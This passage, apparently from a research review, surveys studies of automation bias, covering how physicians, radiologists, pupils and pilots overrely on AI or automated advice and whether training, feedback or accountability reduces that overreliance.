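In a follow-up, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained physicians would do better when told which answers to doubt. The trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with three deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light, based on the average of three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4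 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure may have added nothing. The lights may also work less well outside the trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes on its own, since they might make the same mistake. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three coding models to predict success, their predictions usually matched but were mostly wrong.

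### Experience in the job

Long professional experience might protect people better than a short course on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023, before most radiologists had used a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

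| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, and a tool that failed this often would probably not stay in clinical use for long, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work. The gap between the first and last rows is more informative, because all three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions.

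A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings of the same brain scans with and without AI, which isolates the harm from being misled. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The study had only nine readers, so one unusually stubborn expert could have affected the result.

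Experts also resist good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their diagnoses. When the AI disagreed with them, senior residents accepted its answer 84% of the time and professors 66%. Professors who kept their own diagnoses were right in only 11 of 26 cases. Those cases may have been harder than average, and the AI may also have been wrong about some of them. Across all the clinicians, though, the final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they switched to the AI's answer and 32% of those where they didn't.

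The same thing happens outside medicine. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutoring decisions. When participants saw only the AI's answer and that answer was correct, experienced tutors were still wrong 21% of the time, compared with 13% for lay participants. The difference disappeared when the answer came with written reasoning.

### Is a little knowledge of AI dangerous?

RAND warns that people who know a moderate amount about AI may rely on it more than anyone else. It cites a study of clinical decision support in which both novices and experts "showed more calibrated trust". If that were right, a short course could do harm by moving novices into the most overreliant group.

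RAND's text doesn't name the study, but the pattern closely matches *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which was not about health care. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. They measured how often people switched their answer after a recommendation (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*). People with a moderate background in AI relied on it too much, and those with the most background relied on it about as much as they should have.

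But the novices were slightly averse to AI. If this is RAND's source, RAND described their underreliance as good calibration. A course that made those novices trust AI more could have improved their decisions, up to a point.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured what people already knew and did not train anyone. People who have learned a little about AI may be enthusiasts, and their enthusiasm could explain the overreliance. To find out whether a little training causes overreliance, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a group of novices.

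### What kind of training?

General AI literacy courses explain how a model produces text and why it makes mistakes, in the hope that people will then stop treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. The workshop covered the theory and had pupils practise judging prompts and answers. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

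Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Also, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

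Clerc and colleagues cite a less encouraging experiment, Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). High school students who read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limits followed its wrong advice about as often as students who hadn't, and ignored more of its correct advice. The text gave them a reason to distrust ChatGPT but no practice in judging when they should. That may be why the workshop did better, though the two studies measured different things.

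Employers may learn little from testing such courses with a questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, but no higher on recognising persuasion by AI. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking didn't predict how well they did.

A second approach is to let people practise on cases where the tool fails. They may remember being fooled by a plausible wrong answer better than they remember a warning, and they also get practice at checking. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people running a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the diagnostic aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025)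 describes a game for children built on visual puzzles, where an AI's mistakes are easier to see than in text.

Practice sessions have to include the AI's successes as well as its mistakes. Romeo and Conti describe a proposal by Nourani and colleagues for sessions that show both. Nourani's research suggests that the order matters, since experts who saw an AI make mistakes early on developed a lasting distrust of it. The examples also go out of date. A course based on the failures of a 2024 model would now teach people to distrust answers that are mostly right.

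Feedback on a person's own reliance might help, because people who never learn that they followed a wrong answer have no reason to change. In an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. According to Romeo and Conti, feedback about trust did not help users recognise wrong recommendations. Feedback is also hard to give in most jobs, because nobody knows the right answer until much later, if ever. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend would avoid this problem.

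The most specific kind of training gives people rules for when to defer to the AI. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) look for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words, and new users learn the descriptions before they start. One rule might be to ignore the AI on dark, blurry images. In user studies on object detection and question answering, the method could make people and AI more accurate together.

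With rules of this kind, people know which answers to check, which a general warning can't achieve. But someone has to collect cases with known answers first, and repeat this whenever the developer changes the model. A plain summary of how well a tool does on familiar tasks takes less work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests such a summary because a benchmark score of 85% is of little use to an ordinary user.

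### Making people answer for their accuracy

All this training is meant to correct what people believe about a tool, but people can overrely on a tool they already distrust. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 40 students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

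The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94%, so teaching them its accuracy would have raised their opinion of it. They had a reliable way to check each instruction on the same screen, but often didn't use it or didn't act on what it showed.

Accountability might give people a reason to check an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using similar simulated tasks. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer events that the aid hadn't flagged. RAND reports the same result, in almost the same words, as part of its clinical study, so this claim too probably comes from outside health care.

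Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Making pilots accountable may also have had little effect because they already feel responsible, since their licences and lives depend on their decisions.

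Romeo and Conti go further, writing that accountability "lacks empirical support" as a remedy. They rely partly on a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which 93 people chose between job candidates with AI advice. Reminding participants that they were responsible had no significant effect on automation bias, while telling them that the system could make errors led them to check more. But their review covered only studies published since 2015, so it left out the experiment from 2000. A written reminder is also weaker than knowing that somebody will assess your accuracy. The evidence is mixed, and an employer who wants more accurate decisions would do better to measure accuracy than to remind staff in training that they are responsible.

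### What training can cost

Most of these experiments understate the harm that suspicion does, because their tools are wrong so often. Suppose that after a course, a user rejects half of a tool's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. For simplicity, assume the user replaces every rejected wrong answer with a right one and every rejected right answer with a wrong one.

| Tool's accuracy | Right answers in 100 if the user accepts everything | Right answers in 100 after the course |
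|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 70 |
| 70% | 70 | 78 |
| 90% | 90 | 86 |

The same course looks excellent in a trial where half the advice is wrong, but it does harm when the tool is right more than about 83% of the time, as in a job where it is right nine times in ten. In medicine, accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than refusing a right one, which would justify more suspicion than the 83% figure suggests. But a trial of training should still report both kinds of mistake, with the tool wrong about as often as it is in real use.

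Nobody knows how long the benefits of training last. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks. Talking to a chatbot helped them judge false claims, but their accuracy without it declined over that time. This study tested help from a chatbot, not training, so it's only a loose guide. An office worker who sees a tool succeed for six months may well forget a two-hour workshop.

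Training also can't give users more time. The physicians in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case and no patients waiting, unlike a doctor who has two minutes per patient. Trained people also struggle with poor screens and controls. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

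If a hospital trains its doctors to expect mistakes from an AI tool but doesn't give them time to check its output, the training may protect the hospital more than its patients. After a misdiagnosis, the hospital could produce a certificate showing that the doctor knew the tool made mistakes.
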